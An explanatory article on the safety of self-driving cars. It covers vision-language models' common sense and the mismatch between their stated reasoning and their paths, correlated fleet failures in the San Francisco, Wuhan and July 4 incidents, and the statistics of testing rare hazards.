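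A language model could check a scene for unusual combinations. Given a description such as "residential street, parked cars, speed limit 85", it could flag the speed limit as implausible using knowledge that isn't in any driving recording. But it can check only what is in the description, so it would miss smoke that the perception system had left out.

Operators don't appear to publish detection and false-alarm rates for such alarms in their cars, but Mammen and colleagues measured something close to this for vision-language models. They gave each answer an uncertainty score, designed to account for whether the relevant parts of the image supported it, and tested how well the score separated wrong answers from right ones. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 50 percent is no better than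 guessing.

On the Boston and Singapore questions, Qwen3.5-9B scored 67 percent with clean images and 60 percent with glare. If the uncertainty scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 10 percent of the right answers would catch about 25 percent of the wrong ones in clean images and 18 percent in glare. Another model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, fell from 64.7 to 52.1 percent, which makes its warning almost useless in glare. These models also made more mistakes in glare than with clean images.

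### Why a false alarm also costs safety

As with smoke and steam, a lower threshold catches more real cases but also raises more false alarms. Even a tiny error rate adds up because the software checks so often. Suppose it checks ten frames a second and wrongly flags one in 100,000. At 36,000 frames an hour, it raises a false alarm about every 2.8 hours. If the car meets a truly dangerous new scene once in 1,000 hours, there are about 360 false alarms for each real one. In practice, errors in neighbouring frames tend to occur together, so there would be fewer but longer alarms.

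If the car brakes hard at each alarm, the drivers behind it face the same danger as those behind the Tesla that stopped for a billboard. If it asks a remote assistant for help, an assistant who has dismissed hundreds of false alarms may dismiss the real one too. Engineers could require the alarm to last half a second before the car responds, but a car at 60 mph travels 44 feet in that time.

In one Fail2Drive test, PlanT 2.0 overreacted to a single mailbox on the centre line, clear of the car's path. It swerved widely around the mailbox and risked hitting other vehicles. Gerstenecker and colleagues think the mailbox resembled the traffic cones in CARLA's construction scenes. PlanT and SimLingo also drove about 10 percent slower on average in scenes where the added object was irrelevant. PlanT had no novelty detector, but a car with an oversensitive one could swerve in a similar way.

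### Do vision-language models supply common sense?

A model trained on text and pictures about more than driving may have general knowledge that driving recordings lack. In August, Waymo (2026) described its vision-language model as a source of high-level hints that help the car in situations far outside its usual training data. The company added that such models are slow and have too little spatial awareness to drive on their own. In December 2025, Waymo had given a vehicle on fire in the road ahead as an example of such a situation. That same month, one of its cars drove past flares into the Hollywood fire scene. Nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the model failed to recognize that scene, the rest of the software gave its output too little weight, or the car wasn't using the model at all.

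NVIDIA, the chip company, gives language a larger role. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Alpamayo-R1* that imitation remains brittle in rare, dangerous scenes even with larger models and more data, because examples are sparse and the models have a limited grasp of causes. They propose a vision-language-action model that generates a path together with a short written reason, such as stopping for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. NVIDIA says its Alpamayo models can think through novel scenes step by step (James, 2026, *Nvidia launches Alpmayo family to accelerate safe, reasoning-based autonomous vehicle development*).

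Waymo and NVIDIA have a commercial interest in these claims. The written reasoning can supply common sense only if it depends on what the cameras record and the car's path depends on the reasoning. Researchers have tested both dependencies, though mostly on publicly released models.

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, kept about 95 percent of its score on driving questions when the researchers replaced the pictures with black images. A question about what to do when a pedestrian is ahead already suggests that the car should slow down, so a model can give a plausible answer without a picture. The high score also points to a flaw in the grading, which rewarded answers that could not have been based on the scene.

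In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) tested six smaller open models with yes-or-no questions. They asked about photographs of clear days, then used software to add fog, rain or snow and repeated the questions. On average the models changed their answer in only 29 percent of cases. This is not an error rate, because some answers should stay the same, such as whether the scene contains a traffic light.

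All six models did better on night scenes than on clear daytime ones, although the daytime pictures are easier to make out. This is probably because many of the questions concern precautions such as switching on the headlights, and at night the right answer is usually yes. The gap was widest for Moondream 2B, which was right 80 percent of the time at night and 37 percent on clear days. That is what we'd expect from a model that mostly answers yes. When the team reversed the meaning of the weather questions by adding a "not", only one of the six models did clearly better than chance.

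Other evidence is more favourable. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested three driving models by erasing from the camera images the object that a model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck. Across more than 400 erased objects, the models' new reasoning consistently stopped mentioning the object, so their written reasons do depend on the image to some extent.

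### Does the written reason steer the car?

Manalu and colleagues also tested whether the path depends on the reasoning. They left the images alone and edited the text, for example by changing "nudge left" to "nudge right", then measured how far the planned path moved and subtracted the movement that a harmless rewording caused. For Alpamayo-1.5, the successor to Alpamayo-R1, the most effective edit moved the path by about 0.64 metres on average, a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did. The reasoning therefore has some influence on this model, but much less than the images.

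The team then compared the unedited text with the unedited path. In 155 scenes, Alpamayo-1.5 generated text that committed it to moving left or right, but the path ended on the stated side in only 71 of them, about what chance would give. Some mismatches may come from judging direction by where the path ends, since a car that nudges left on a road that bends right could end up on the right. Even so, a passenger or an investigator could not rely on the text to learn what the car was about to do.

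The path of another model, AutoVLA, ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset and 66 of 74 on another, which seems much better. But in the editing test, deleting AutoVLA's reasoning altogether moved the path far more than replacing it with a decision from a different scene. The text and the path may agree because both follow from the same images and driving instructions, not because the text determines the path.

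SimLingo's failures in Fail2Drive show that a driving model can fail even when its text and actions match. When a group of people walked along the lane ahead, the model often generated text about following a car or cyclist that didn't exist. It slowed down, as it would behind a vehicle, but hit the pedestrians in 87 percent of these runs.

Training a model only to predict paths accurately may not make its stated reasons match its actions. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), the versions with the most accurate paths were among the most likely to give reasons that didn't match their actions. A version trained for consistency matched better, but its path accuracy was about 5 percent lower. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes checking for mismatches while the car is driving. A mismatch could be another warning of an unfamiliar scene, although this check would miss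 cases like SimLingo's, where the text and the path contain the same mistake.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests a more specific part of common sense, knowing what matters in a scene. At a junction, a green light may be the reason the car proceeds. A pedestrian waiting beside the crosswalk doesn't affect the car yet but would if they stepped onto it, and a car parked on the shoulder is irrelevant. The benchmark has 7,285 questions about these distinctions, drawn from real street scenes. The best of 13 models answered 70.6 percent correctly. Random guessing would get about 46 percent, given the mix of two-option and four-option questions, and four models did worse than that.

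Models that gave better answers did not plan better paths. When Chembu and colleagues described a change to the scene, most models either overreacted or kept the path they had planned for the original scene. A language model drafted each scene's causal structure, and human reviewers corrected 46 percent of the drafts, so some errors may remain in the answer key. Still, a few errors are unlikely to explain the lack of a link between answers and paths.

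### Would more data and larger models be enough?

One explanation for all these failures is that the models are too small and have had too little training. NVIDIA's newer Alpamayo 2 Super has 32 billion parameters, up from 10 billion, and Hugging Face's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* claims that the increase improves reasoning and path prediction in rare scenes. Gangisetty and colleagues' results give this view some support. The three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered 76 to 78 percent of the weather questions correctly, compared with 60 to 67 percent for the three with 2 or 3 billion. Most of the tests above used models in this size range, partly because a car needs its answer quickly, so they show little about what the largest models could do if they were fast enough to run in a car.

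More driving data should help too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 kinds of rare event and each happens once in a billion miles. A fleet that has driven 270 million miles, as Waymo's had by July, would have met about 24 percent of them at least once. After 2.7 billion miles, it would have met about 93 percent. But one example may be too few to learn from, and each first encounter happens on a public road with an unprepared car. Waymo tries to speed this up by generating scenes its fleet has never met, though The Decoder notes that its announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluations.

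Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, argues that neural networks generalize well close to their training examples but unreliably further away, so more examples extend the reliable range without removing its limit. He would combine the networks with explicit knowledge and rules. PlanT's behaviour at the blocked road fits this argument. It had the exact position of every obstacle but still failed because the obstacles differed in size and placement from those in its training, whereas a person can stop for hay bales across a road without having seen them there before.

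A defender of scale could reply that PlanT learned from a narrow set of simulated scenes, and that a model with broader experience would learn the general concept of a blocked road. The small loss in scenes that required only slowing or stopping suggests that some general learning takes place. Fail2Drive can't settle the question because Gerstenecker and colleagues did not vary the amount of training data. A better test would be to train ever larger models on ever more data, exclude the altered scenarios from training, and measure whether the gap between the paired routes closes. If it shrank steadily towards zero, Marcus's objection would be much weaker.

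The type of training matters as well as the amount. Chembu and colleagues compared driving models with the general models they were built from. Driving training lowered scores on causal questions by 2 to 34 percentage points, and the design of the training explained the differences better than model size did. A company that adds driving data to a general model may therefore remove some of the common sense it wanted from that model.

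Waymo doesn't fully side with either camp. It uses large models, but Thirumalai told Axios that even the best ones, with trillions of parameters, still hallucinate, and that a car has no refresh button. Regardless of who is right about scale, an operator can add a separate check that rejects any path through space that the sensors detect as occupied or can't measure. This would stop a car in front of Fail2Drive's wall if the check received the lidar data directly. It wouldn't keep the car from accepting an 85 mph limit on an empty residential street, because the space ahead is clear.

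## Why can a whole fleet make the same mistake?

If one car accepts an 85 mph limit on an empty residential street, other cars with the same software will probably accept it too when they reach the sign. Engineers call this a correlated failure, or common-cause failure. How many cars it affects depends on what they share.

### What the cars share

Every car with a given software version carries the same trained model, so all of them would plan essentially the same path if given exactly the same sensor data. But no two cars record quite the same scene. One may reach a sign in shade and another in sun, so one may misread it while the other doesn't. Cars that share a model therefore have similar failures, but not identical ones.

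A map error is more uniform. If somebody enters a street's speed limit as 85 instead of 35, every car that downloads the map has the wrong limit, regardless of lighting. Sensors of the same design also share physical limitations, so a second robotaxi arriving at a smoky fire scene can't detect things any farther away than the one already there.

The cars in a fleet share a limited number of remote assistants. Suppose there are ten assistants and each request takes one of them 30 seconds, so they can answer 20 a minute. If 15 requests arrive each minute, the wait is short, but at 25 the queue grows by five a minute, and after half an hour a new request has to wait seven and a half minutes. This can happen without any car making an error, if enough of them have a reason to ask for help at the same time.

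The cars also depend on mobile networks and on the operator's servers. If the software stops a car whenever it loses contact with those servers, a fault in one data centre can stop cars all over a city, even on clear roads in good weather.

### How a shared flaw changes the numbers

If 400 cars encounter dark traffic lights on the same evening, and each has a 1 percent chance of failing independently of the others, the average number of failures is $np = 400 \times 0.01 = 4$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{np(1-p)} \approx 2$. Between two and six cars fail on about 80 percent of such evenings. The chance that 20 or more fail is less than 1 in 100 million.

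Now suppose one shared flaw determines the outcome for every car, and 1 percent of such evenings trigger it. The average is still 4, but the number on any one evening is either 0 or 400, and the standard deviation is about 40. On 99 evenings out of 100, the operator would find nothing wrong.

Real fleets fall somewhere between these extremes. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the failures of any two cars, the variance of the number that fail is

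$$\mathrm{Var}(N) = np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho]$$

Each car contributes $p(1-p)$ to the variance, and its correlation with each of the other $n-1$ cars adds $\rho\,p(1-p)$. With $\rho = 0.1$, the variance for 400 cars is about 162 and the standard deviation about 13. At this correlation, if one car has failed, the chance that any other particular car also fails is about 11 percent rather than 1 percent.

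The table gives the results for fleets of two sizes.

| Relation between failures | 400 cars: average | 400 cars: standard deviation | 4,000 cars: average | 4,000 cars: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4 | 2 | 40 | 6 |
| Correlation of 0.1 | 4 | 13 | 40 | 126 |
| One flaw decides for all | 4 | 40 | 40 | 398 |

If cars fail independently, the share that fails is more predictable in a larger fleet, because the standard deviation of the number of failures grows more slowly than the number of cars. If failures are even modestly correlated, that standard deviation grows almost in proportion to the fleet. Waymo has nearly 4,000 cars across 15 metropolitan areas, according to Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*. Unlike a local power cut, a bad software release could affect all of them.

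### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly one-third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) counted 829 of its cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Waymo designed its cars to treat a junction with dead lights as a four-way stop, as an ordinary driver does, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

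In some cases, however, the software also sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm that the car could safely go, and the car waited for the answer. This caused little trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal, the answers slowed, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., the cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, seems to have counted stops as cars when it reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis in a summary. The cars averaged about two stops each, and Waymo says that some of the stops were ordinary traffic delays. More than 96 percent of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. SFCTA counted at least 63 cases in which somebody had to retrieve the car.

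*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written also on behalf of the city's emergency, fire and police departments, reports 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a unit on its way to a fire. The count of 42 is probably too low, because city workers dealing with the emergency had little time to file reports.

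Waymo's telephone line for first responders was also overloaded. Dispatchers called it 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. SFMTA says the line had already failed during an emergency in June 2025, when five calls produced no effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

Phil Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stall appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The evidence mostly supports him, since the cars followed their design and the human support staff could not keep up. But that design included the rule that made a car wait for confirmation. Waymo says it introduced these checks during its early deployment and that they worked in smaller outages. They failed when hundreds of cars needed the same few people on one evening, so the driving policy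 and the staffing both contributed.

The size of the backlog is still hard to explain. At a city hearing in March, Waymo said it had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, The Voice of San Francisco reports. If all 70 had been on duty in December and each check had taken 30 seconds, they could have answered 140 requests a minute. Even if every one of 7,000 crossings had required a check, and all had taken place between noon and 6 p.m., the average would have been only about 19 requests a minute. Perhaps the checks took much longer, far fewer assistants were available, or the requests came in a burst. Cars caught in the resulting traffic may also have sent other kinds of requests. Waymo has not published the number of requests, and at the hearing it declined to disclose the ratio of assistants to cars.

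Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, speculates in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that operators may also have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, which would lengthen delays beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. An assistant who answers requests in order of arrival may tell a car to go while the car in front of it is still waiting for an answer. To clear the jam, somebody has to free the cars in the right order, which requires software that treats them as a group.

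Waymo now alerts its staff when requests about dead signals suddenly increase, and they can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there ask for help less often. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, says regulators should also require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, and Koopman calls for proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. That is a harder test, because an earthquake could cut off power and mobile networks together. More assistants would shorten the queue of requests, but they could not help a car that had lost its connection.

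### The Wuhan freeze of March 2026

In Wuhan, the connection itself seems to have failed. On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across the city. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites a traffic officer who said at least 100 had stopped. Police reported no injuries, but Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of other vehicles rear-ending stopped robotaxis. One passenger, whose car stopped on an elevated ring road, spent nearly two hours on a journey that normally takes 20 minutes. About half an hour after the car stopped, an automated message gave the cause as a "network issue".

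Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that so many cars stopping at once pointed to a breakdown in communication with Baidu's servers rather than a failure of the driving software. The timing does suggest a shared cause, because cars on different roads do not all misread their surroundings in the same few minutes unless something connects them. But a faulty update or a mistaken command from the servers could also have stopped them together.

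*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), gives a more definite explanation. The cars reportedly lost contact with the cloud platform, which triggered their minimal-risk strategy, and they stopped where they were. The article names no source for this. Wuhan's transport bureau said in April that the authorities would publish their investigation's findings. In September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that Apollo Go had still not disclosed the cause or its repairs, although the service had partly restarted.

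If the explanation is correct, the weakness was in how the cars responded to losing their connection. A car without a connection still has its sensors and whatever driving software and maps it carries, so it should usually be able to reach the side of the road or the next exit. Zhu says the cars should have done this. A human driver would not stop in the traffic lane of an elevated road because their phone lost its signal. A draft national standard, completed in June, would require Chinese systems to control the car locally when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails.

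Passengers also had trouble getting help. One said the system repeatedly cut him off when he pressed the emergency button, and that he called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). It is unclear whether the original fault disabled the emergency line or too many people were calling at once. Either way, a safeguard that depends on the same network or staff as the cars may be unavailable when it is most needed.

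### Fireworks and queues on 4 July 2026

San Francisco's robotaxis failed in groups again on 4 July 2026, this time without a power outage. More than 100,000 people had gathered on the waterfront for fireworks, and many left at the same time. Maxwell (2026), in *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire*, reports that Waymo blamed "extreme traffic congestion" and said several of its vehicles had been caught in it. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* gives a higher number and adds that some cars ran out of power and needed towing.

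At least two Waymos drove over lit fireworks that night, in separate incidents. One was carrying passengers, and the other was empty and caught fire. A person would normally stop short of a burning firework or go around it. Both cars presumably used a similar driving policy, so a shared flaw is plausible. But two cases don't establish a correlation, and nobody outside Waymo knows how many lit fireworks its cars encountered. If they encountered 200 and failed independently 1 percent of the time, we would expect two failures.

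The queue near the Presidio is better evidence of a shared policy. A disabled Waymo stood at Lake and Arguello, and other robotaxis lined up behind it instead of driving around. Waiting behind a stopped car is usually right in heavy traffic, and human drivers did the same at first. After several minutes without movement, they gradually worked out that the line was not going to move and overtook the cars one by one. The robotaxis either did not register the lack of movement or could not act on it.

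Engineers call this a cascading failure, because one breakdown causes the next. Suppose each stalled robotaxi traps an average of $r$ others, and each of those traps $r$ more. If $r$ is below 1, a single breakdown stops a total of

$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

cars. With $r = 0.45$, the total is about two. If the number of robotaxis on the street doubles and $r$ rises to 0.9, it is ten. A policy that causes little trouble while robotaxis are rare can therefore block a road once they are common, without any change to the software. Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the state what it could do about the problem, as Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reports.

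### Would a second model or sensor fail independently?

A natural remedy is to add a second system that checks the first. If each missed one dangerous scene in 1,000, both would miss only one in a million, provided their failures were independent. That is a strong assumption, and software engineers already had reason to doubt it 40 years ago.

The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs to the same specification, for a simplified missile-defence problem. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed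 together on about 125 inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once.

Some inputs were harder than others, so programmers who had not copied one another still made mistakes on the same ones. Student programs from the 1980s are very different from neural networks, so the tenfold excess doesn't carry over to cars. But the reason for it still applies, because smoke or glare can make a scene hard for any model that relies on a camera.

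Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had put this into a formula a year earlier. Let $\theta$ be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a particular input. The chance that two separately written programs both fail on a random input is

$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

Assuming independence gives only the term $(E[\theta])^2$ and leaves out the variance, which is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others. For example, suppose 1 percent of scenes are smoky, and two driving models each fail in 20 percent of smoky scenes and 0.1 percent of ordinary ones. Each model fails in about 3,000 scenes per million. Under independence, both would fail together in nine scenes per million, but the full formula gives about 400. The second model is still useful, because it cuts undetected failures to less than a seventh, but it is far less useful than multiplying the two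 failure rates suggests.

For two different kinds of system, A and B, the variance becomes a covariance:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The covariance is small if the scenes that are hard for A are not especially hard for B. It can even be negative, and then the pair does better than independence would predict. So what to pair with a camera depends on the danger: lidar in darkness, radar in thick smoke and the map for an absurd speed limit.

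Research on language models gives another reason to doubt that a second trained model would make independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them. Driving companies collect their own recordings, so their models may differ more than language models do. But companies that start from the same general model may inherit the same gaps, and a fault could then affect several fleets at once.

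Researchers call widespread reliance on one model an algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a field planted with a single crop that one disease can destroy. An operator could try to avoid this within its own fleet. If it divided 400 cars into ten groups of 40, each running different software with an independent 1 percent chance of failing, the standard deviation would fall from 40 to about 13, the same as for a correlation of 0.1. But Knight and Leveson's result suggests that the versions would not be independent, and the operator would have ten systems to test and repair instead of one.

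### What sharing is good for

Sharing software also has a large advantage, because a company can use one car's mistake to improve every car. After the power cut, Waymo updated its whole fleet with more information about outages, and Zoox sent new software to all 105 of its cars after one drove into smoke. A person who learns how to handle a dark junction improves only their own driving, and each year's new drivers have to learn the same lesson.

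An operator can also withdraw all its cars at once. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo did this in the city in November 2026, after several robotaxis could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Regulators have similar power. *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (KTVU, 2026) reports a statewide order that followed encounters with construction zones on Highway 101 alone. Cars with the same software are likely to repeat an error elsewhere, so it can make sense to restrict all of them after a few fail, even though it would make little sense to ban every human driver from the freeways because a few had misjudged some roadworks.

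Correlation by itself does not raise the average number of failures. If a shared system learns quickly enough to reduce each car's chance of failing from 1 percent to 0.2 percent, the average among 400 cars falls from 4 to 0.8, even if they always fail together. The average is probably the right way to judge a fleet on ordinary crashes, since the harm from separate crashes roughly adds up. At the March hearing, Waymo said that its cars had 88 percent fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries in San Francisco than human drivers. If that figure is right, it is a strong argument for the shared system.

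Blocked roads are different, because 400 stalled cars can do far more than 100 times the harm of four. Drivers can get around four, but 400 may close every route an ambulance could take. Suppose, for illustration, that the harm grows with the square of the number of stalled cars. The expected harm is then proportional to

$$E[N^2] = \mathrm{Var}(N) + (E[N])^2$$

Nobody has measured how the harm from stalled robotaxis grows, but this example assumes that it grows with the square of the number of cars that fail at once. For 400 independent cars, each with a 1 percent chance of failing, the expected harm is about 20. For 400 cars that always fail together, but only 0.2 percent of the time, it is 320, or 16 times as much, although the average number of failures is five times lower. The shared system would have to be more than 80 times less likely to fail than an independent car to do less harm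 by this measure. This explains how a fleet can have an excellent crash record and still be a serious problem for a city's emergency services.

Human drivers' failures are also partly correlated, and a fair comparison must take this into account. In the pile-ups on Interstate 75 and Interstate 55, fog and smoke affected many drivers at once, and each collision put an obstacle in the path of the next driver. Human drivers also contributed to the San Francisco gridlock in December. But fog affects only the drivers in it, while a server fault can affect cars on every road in a city at once.

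Correlation also reduces how much an operator can learn from a good record. Suppose 400 cars get through a power cut without a failure. If their failures have a correlation of $\rho$, the number of independent trials that would give an equally precise estimate of the failure rate is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, the 400 cars count as about ten independent cars. If one shared flaw determines whether they all fail, they count as one, and the operator has to test the fleet in many different power cuts, on the road or in simulation, to find out how often it fails.

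## How do operators test for conditions they seldom meet?

Driving on public roads is the most realistic test, but power cuts and burning buildings are too rare for operators to learn from them only as they happen. Operators therefore also stage rare events on test tracks, simulate them and release new software in small steps.

### What the crash record covers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. Because 3 is a small number, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent.

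Crashes with any reported injury fell by 82 percent, but the reduction in Waymo's data depends heavily on the type of crash.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |

Rear-end crashes fell the least and make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The figures include crashes regardless of fault, so many of these may be inattentive human drivers hitting robotaxis. But rear-end crashes caused by a robotaxi braking hard for a cloud of steam would also be counted.

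Waymo's researchers produced these figures, though they used crash reports that NHTSA requires and published the data for others to check. Peer-reviewed papers describe the method, and the latest covers 56.7 million miles. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles and found 88 percent fewer for property damage and 92 percent fewer for bodily injury, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all the companies that report to NHTSA. It can't measure crash rates because it has no mileage data, but its results are consistent with the other studies. Together, these studies are good evidence that Waymo's cars crash much less than people do in ordinary city driving.

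The comparison is much weaker evidence about unusual conditions. It leaves out freeways, the cities it covers have almost no snow, and Waymo says it has too few miles to draw conclusions about deaths. The human figures also include people who drove through storms and floods, when an operator might have parked its cars. Most importantly, Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its car. A robotaxi that drives into a fire scene, holds up an ambulance or speeds down a residential street doesn't appear in the record unless there is contact.

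### How much does a clean record rule out?

Suppose a fleet drives $n$ miles without a failure of some kind. If the chance of that failure is $p$ per mile, the chance of such a clean record is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

This equals 5 percent when $np = \ln 20$, which is almost exactly 3. If the true rate were higher than $3/n$, the fleet would have had less than a 5 percent chance of having no failures. Statisticians call this the rule of three and use $3/n$ as a 95 percent upper bound on the rate.

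For all 271.3 million miles, the bound would be about one failure in 90 million miles, averaged over all conditions. If one mile in 100,000 is smoky (an assumed figure), Waymo's cars have driven about 2,700 smoky miles. Even a record of no failures in smoke would only rule out rates above one failure per 900 smoky miles.

A rate just below that limit would still be a problem for a large fleet. Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million miles by the end of March, so the fleet drove about 50 million more in the next three months. At that pace, it would drive about 2,000 smoky miles a year and fail in about two places.

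The calculation also treats each smoky mile as a separate trial, although many smoky miles come from the same fire. If the 2,700 miles came from 300 fires, and a car's success depended mostly on the particular fire, there would be only 300 trials, and the bound would be one failure per 100 fires.

Software updates weaken the evidence further. Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions, which makes the overall comparison more precise. But a new version may have lost an ability that an old one had, and no one can detect that loss from the old version's miles.

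### Many different rare hazards

*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) attributes the difficulty of testing to the rarity of dangerous events combined with the enormous number of ways driving scenes can vary. An operator may therefore have a very long list of hazards, smoke among them, and few examples of each.

Whether the operator can work through that list depends on how quickly the risk falls from one hazard to the next. We rank all hazards by the risk they add and assume that the hazard in position $k$ adds a risk proportional to $1/k^a$. The table gives the share of the total risk left after an operator completely fixes the top hazards.

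| Hazards fixed | Risk left if $a = 2$ | Risk left if $a = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | 75% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 47% |

When $a$ is 2, fixing the ten worst hazards removes almost all the risk. When $a$ is 1.1, the list of hazards has a heavy tail, and fixing a thousand of them still leaves nearly half the risk.

Ed Olson of May Mobility told Tech Brew that some developers treat edge cases like Pokémon, as if a car would be ready for anything once they had collected them all. He says this works badly because new situations never stop appearing.

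*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) also describes the range of driving conditions as potentially heavy-tailed, but adds that a rare case isn't necessarily a difficult one. A car that has never encountered a person in a dinosaur costume may still stop for one. So if the driving model generalizes well, strange scenes could have a heavy tail without the scenes that cause failures having one. The models in Fail2Drive often didn't generalize well, even when only one thing in a familiar scene had changed.

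### Staging the scene on a test track

The most direct way to test how a self-driving car handles a rare event is to stage it. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes physical tests of new software on a closed course and a much larger number of simulated tests.

Testers can easily stage an absurd speed limit. They can put a standard 85 mph plate on a mock residential street, drive the car past it and check whether the car speeds up. They can then change the street, the map or the plate and repeat the test.

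Testers can also stage a fire scene with a parked fire engine, a hose across the road, people in protective clothing and a smoke machine. Most smoke machines produce liquid droplets, not soot, and these may affect a lidar differently from the smoke of a burning building. If the car passes all of 100 runs, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3 percent on its failure rate, and only for that scene. Testers can't stage an eclipse on a street, but an evening drive comes close, and Torc drove during a real eclipse.

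Waymo's collision avoidance programme also tests the car in thousands of scenarios, many of them simulated, in which it must brake or swerve immediately. Waymo compares the car with a computer model of a human driver who is unimpaired and already looking at the danger. In a related study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its system in each driver's place. It reports that the system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver.

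These are demanding tests of reaction, but they cover few common-sense failures. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes each conflict as beginning with the actions of another road user. A car can misjudge smoke or a speed limit without anyone else doing anything dangerous.

Waymo separately tests whether its cars obey traffic rules. A car that wrongly accelerates to 85 could pass such a test because it is obeying the speed limit sign. The test detects this mistake only if its designers have already decided that the car should doubt the sign.

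### Replaying and editing real drives

Operators can test new software far more often by running it on recordings of past drives, but finding useful recordings is a large job. Laura Major, who runs the robotaxi company Motional, said at the CES 2026 technology show that less than 1 percent of the data its fleet collects is helpful, according to Tech Brew. Motional therefore built Omnitag, a system that uses machine learning to search video, audio and lidar recordings.

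In the simplest replay, the new software receives the recorded sensor data and engineers check what it would have done. But once the software brakes earlier than the original car did, the recording no longer matches the simulated car's position. A driver behind who had plenty of room in the recording might now have to brake too. The simulator therefore has to calculate new sensor data and predict how that driver would react. Webb and colleagues acknowledge considerable uncertainty about human reactions.

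A slower method avoids much of this uncertainty. The new software drives a real car on public roads while a trained person supervises. When the person takes over, engineers simulate only the next few seconds to find out whether the car would have crashed without help. However, they can't use this method to test a rare event, such as a fire, until the car encounters one.

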